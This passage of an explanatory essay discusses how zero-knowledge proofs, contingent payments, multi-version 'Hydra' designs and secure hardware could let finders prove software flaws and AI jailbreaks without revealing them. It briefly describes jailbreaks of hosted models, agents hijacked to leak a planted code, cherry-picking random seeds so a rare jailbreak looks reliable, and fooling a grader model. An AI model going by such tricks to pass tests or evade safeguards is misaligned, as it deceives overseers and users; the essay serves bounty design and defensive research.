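With both methods, the verifier still learns the type of flaw and a limit on how many steps the attack takes. In the OpenSSL case, the verifier also learned the maximum length of the malicious message, but not which part of the program was at fault. The finder must also choose the right statement to prove. For example, a proof that a program crashes would not earn a bounty for a flaw that lets attackers steal data.

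### A forged proof

Researchers have since described wider uses. *Constraint-Level Design of zkEVMs* (2025) explains how a finder could prove an attack on a blockchain program while revealing only the accounts' state before and after it and keeping the transactions in between secret. The most prominent recent case, however, involved a mathematical attack.

In March 2026, Google researchers and outside colleagues claimed in *Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* that a future quantum computer could break the cryptography protecting many digital currencies with far fewer computing resources than earlier methods required. They kept the attack's design secret and published zero-knowledge proofs of the resources it needs. Google Research's *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* says this let outsiders verify the claims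 without learning sensitive details of the attack.

Two weeks later, Trail of Bits published a false proof that an even better design existed. Google's program counted the resource-intensive operations in a secret design and tested the design on 9,024 random inputs. To save time, the program skipped checking whether each operation had a valid type. Keegan Ryan of Trail of Bits gave operations invalid types, so the program ran them without counting them. His design used about 6 million of the most resource-intensive operations, but the proof listed zero. Google's original verification software accepted the proof.

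Google fixed the errors, and its scientific claims were unaffected. But the case shows that a mathematically valid proof can still be false in the sense that matters to a buyer. *Revealing Semantic Gaps in Zero-Knowledge Virtual Machines via Obligation-Targeted Semantic Fuzzing* (2026) reports 14 other previously unknown flaws in widely used proof software that could have undermined its guarantees. The maintainers confirmed and repaired all of them. A bounty that pays on a proof should therefore name the exact version of the proof software and leave time for someone to challenge the proof.

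Gidney (2026) recounts in *The French have the Quantum Circuits* that a French researcher matched Google's hidden circuit designs in about two months, partly by reading the team's earlier papers. Gidney, one of the Google researchers, no longer favours this kind of disclosure. The announcement drew attention to the problem, and knowing that a solution exists makes it easier to find. Publishing a proof of an AI jailbreak would have the same effect, so a finder should normally send the proof to the buyer privately.

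### Payment on proof

Green and colleagues suggest that a buyer could verify the proof, set the reward and place it in escrow until the finder hands over the attack. A zero-knowledge contingent payment removes the escrow agent as well:

1. The finder encrypts her attack with a secret key. She sends the buyer the encrypted file and a hash of the key.
2. She proves in zero knowledge that the file contains a working attack, and that the key with that hash opens it.
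3. The buyer locks the reward on a blockchain. The program there pays the finder if she publishes a key with the right hash before a deadline, and otherwise refunds the buyer.
4. She publishes the key to collect her money, and the buyer opens the file with it.

Outsiders can see the decryption key but don't have the encrypted file. Gregory Maxwell, a Bitcoin developer, demonstrated the method in 2016 by buying a Sudoku solution for 0.1 bitcoin. A bounty paid this way needs exact rules, as a Sudoku has. Some of the usual disputes remain possible, because the finder could sell the same attack to a criminal and the proof does not show whether someone else reported the flaw earlier.

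### Hydra pays when versions disagree

*Enter the Hydra* (Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, 2018) describes another design, which avoids secret proofs by making the software detect its own flaws. Several independently written versions of the same program run side by side, and the program continues as long as their outputs match. If the outputs differ, at least one version must be wrong, so the program stops and pays whoever supplied the input.

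The method is designed for smart contracts, programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. It could handle 76% of the smart contracts in use over a two-month period. A live example had a $3,000 bounty and used three versions of the same program, each written in a different programming language. Each version had bugs during development, but no bug affected all three.

A thief needs a flaw that makes every version fail in the same way. The exploit gap measures how much rarer such a flaw is than one that affects only some versions. Breidenbach, Daian and colleagues, in *The Hydra Framework for Principled, Automated Bug Bounties*, calculate that if the thief searches as hard as all honest finders combined, the bounty must be at least

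balance / (1 + gap).

The average gap for three versions is an estimated 4,400, based on data from an old NASA experiment. A program holding $1 million would then need a bounty of only $227. With a gap of 75, the low end of the estimates, it would need about $13,200. The bounty can be small because a thief who keeps searching for a complete attack risks losing the reward to someone else.

That argument fails if a thief can get his claim processed before another finder's. Claims on a public blockchain are visible before they take effect, so he could keep a partial flaw to himself and file only when he saw her claim. An ordinary commitment doesn't prevent this, because it hides what she found but not that she found something. Breidenbach and colleagues therefore disguise claims as ordinary transactions until it is too late for anyone to file ahead of them.

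Hydra does not transfer well to language models because two good models can answer a question in different words, whereas two correct versions of a payment program must produce the same balance. Comparing only a safety verdict, such as whether a reply is harmful, would help, but models disagree about borderline replies, so Hydra would pay bounties for trivial cases. Models also tend to make the same mistakes, as Kota's tests of AI resolvers showed, and Hydra would miss any error they all shared.

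### Two secrets, one prover

Whoever makes a zero-knowledge proof needs all the secret inputs. With an open-weight model, whose internal numbers (weights) anyone can download, the finder can run the model and prove that her prompt works. With a hosted model, only the developer has the weights, and it could not make the proof unless she gave it her prompt, which she wanted to avoid.

Secure hardware handles this better because both sides can load their secrets into the same sealed area. The hardware must hide the prompt and the weights from the machine's operator. The developer should also publish a commitment to the weights and filters it uses for the public service, so that the test can check that the loaded ones match. This would not prove that customers were using those weights and filters unless the service also ran on hardware that signed its replies.

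### Choosing the lucky run

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, starting from a number called a seed. Suppose a prompt gets past the safeguards in 1% of runs. A finder who tries 500 seeds has a 99% chance of at least one success. She can then prove that one run succeeded. Green and colleagues warn of the same trick in software that uses randomness as a defence.

To prevent this, the finder should commit to her prompt before the buyer picks the seeds. One proof can then cover all 50 runs of a test and reveal only the number of successes. The tries she abandons must also count, as in any bounty test.

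Fixing the seed does not remove every difference, because rounding can vary between computers. *Sable* (2026) reports that its proof system, also called Sable, fixes every rounding, while an older system, zkLLM, replaces some of the model's functions with approximations. A jailbreak that barely works on the public service might fail in the version that the proof covers, or vice versa.

### What a proof costs for a language model

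Proving time has fallen quickly. The table gives it for each billion parameters (the numbers that make up a model) and each 1,000 tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). All figures come from *Sable*.

| System | Model | Hardware | Seconds | Hides secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | LLaMA-2, 13 billion parameters | A100 graphics processor | 30.2 | Yes |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Processor with 3.5 times as many cores | 0.48 to 0.75 | No |
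| FlashProve (2026) | A much larger model that uses only some parameters for each token | H100 graphics processor and 24 ordinary cores | 0.56, counting only the parameters in use | Yes |

At FlashProve's rate, a 1,000-token run of a model that uses 32 billion parameters per token would take about 18 seconds to prove, and a 50-run test about 15 minutes. For a model that uses 500 billion parameters per token, the test would take almost four hours if the rate held. Long prompts would probably take longer per token, because FlashProve's figure comes from runs of 1,024 tokens. At that length, attention, the part of a model that relates each token to earlier ones, is still a small share of the work.

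A more realistic estimate of the time zkLLM would take to prove a 2,000-token reply from the LLaMA model is about 13 minutes, rather than 18 days. *DiFR* (2025) repeats the older 18-day figure, which assumes 803 seconds for each token. The rate in the table implies that those 803 seconds covered about 2,000 tokens, since the prover can run a finished reply through the model in a single pass.

Proving time still depends heavily on hardware and software. *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) reports that proving 16 tokens of GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, took 104 seconds on 32 processor threads. GPT-2 Large took 526 seconds.

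Checking a proof is already fast. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that, for a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters, zkLLM took 388 seconds to make a 183-kilobyte proof, which a verifier could check in 2.4 seconds. The paper's own method takes only milliseconds for each step, but its proof reveals some of the model's weights and internal values.

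Proving that a model gave a particular reply is therefore becoming practical. None of these measurements involved a jailbreak, and a complete bounty proof would also have to cover the developer's filters and the grading rule.

### No equation for "harmful"

A proof needs an exact rule for success, and some AI flaws have one. For example, a tester can plant a secret code in a file and count an attack as successful if the hijacked agent sends that code to an outside address. A program can easily check this.

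No such rule separates a useful recipe for a weapon from a plausible but useless one. The parties could let a second model grade the reply and include its verdict in the proof, but the finder would then be paid for fooling the grader. If the grader wrongly marks one harmless reply in 10,000 as dangerous, a finder who tries 30,000 harmless prompts has a 95% chance of finding at least one such error. She has to prove only that one, and because the reply is secret, the buyer can't see that it is nonsense.

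Developers would face the same obstacle if they tried to prove that a model is safe. *Zero-Knowledge Model Checking* (Berrang, Giacobbe and colleagues, 2026) shows how the owner of a secret system can prove that it obeys a public specification. The paper's prototype covers systems that a person can write as states and transitions or as simple rules. Nobody has an equally exact specification of harmless behaviour for a language model.

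### What can be proved now

| Claim | Best available method | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| The finder had this report on 3 March | Commitment | Whether the report is correct |
| A small program with public code reaches a forbidden state | Zero-knowledge proof | How serious the flaw is and whether the bounty covers it |
| An open-weight model sends out a planted code in at least 25 of 50 runs | Secure hardware, or a zero-knowledge proof at higher cost | Whether the test resembles real use |
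| A hosted model does the same | Secure hardware, with the developer's cooperation | Whether the developer tested the system its customers use |
| A reply would help someone make a biological weapon | None | Whether the reply is accurate and useful |
| An agent broke into another organisation's computers | Commitments to logs, which reveal later changes | Whether the logs are complete, whose agent it was and what the victim permitted |

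For biological jailbreaks, secure hardware could still reduce what the judge has to see. It could run the finder's secret prompt, sign the model's reply and pass only the reply to an expert in a closed room. The expert would know the reply was genuine and could decide whether it was dangerous, but could not leak the prompt.
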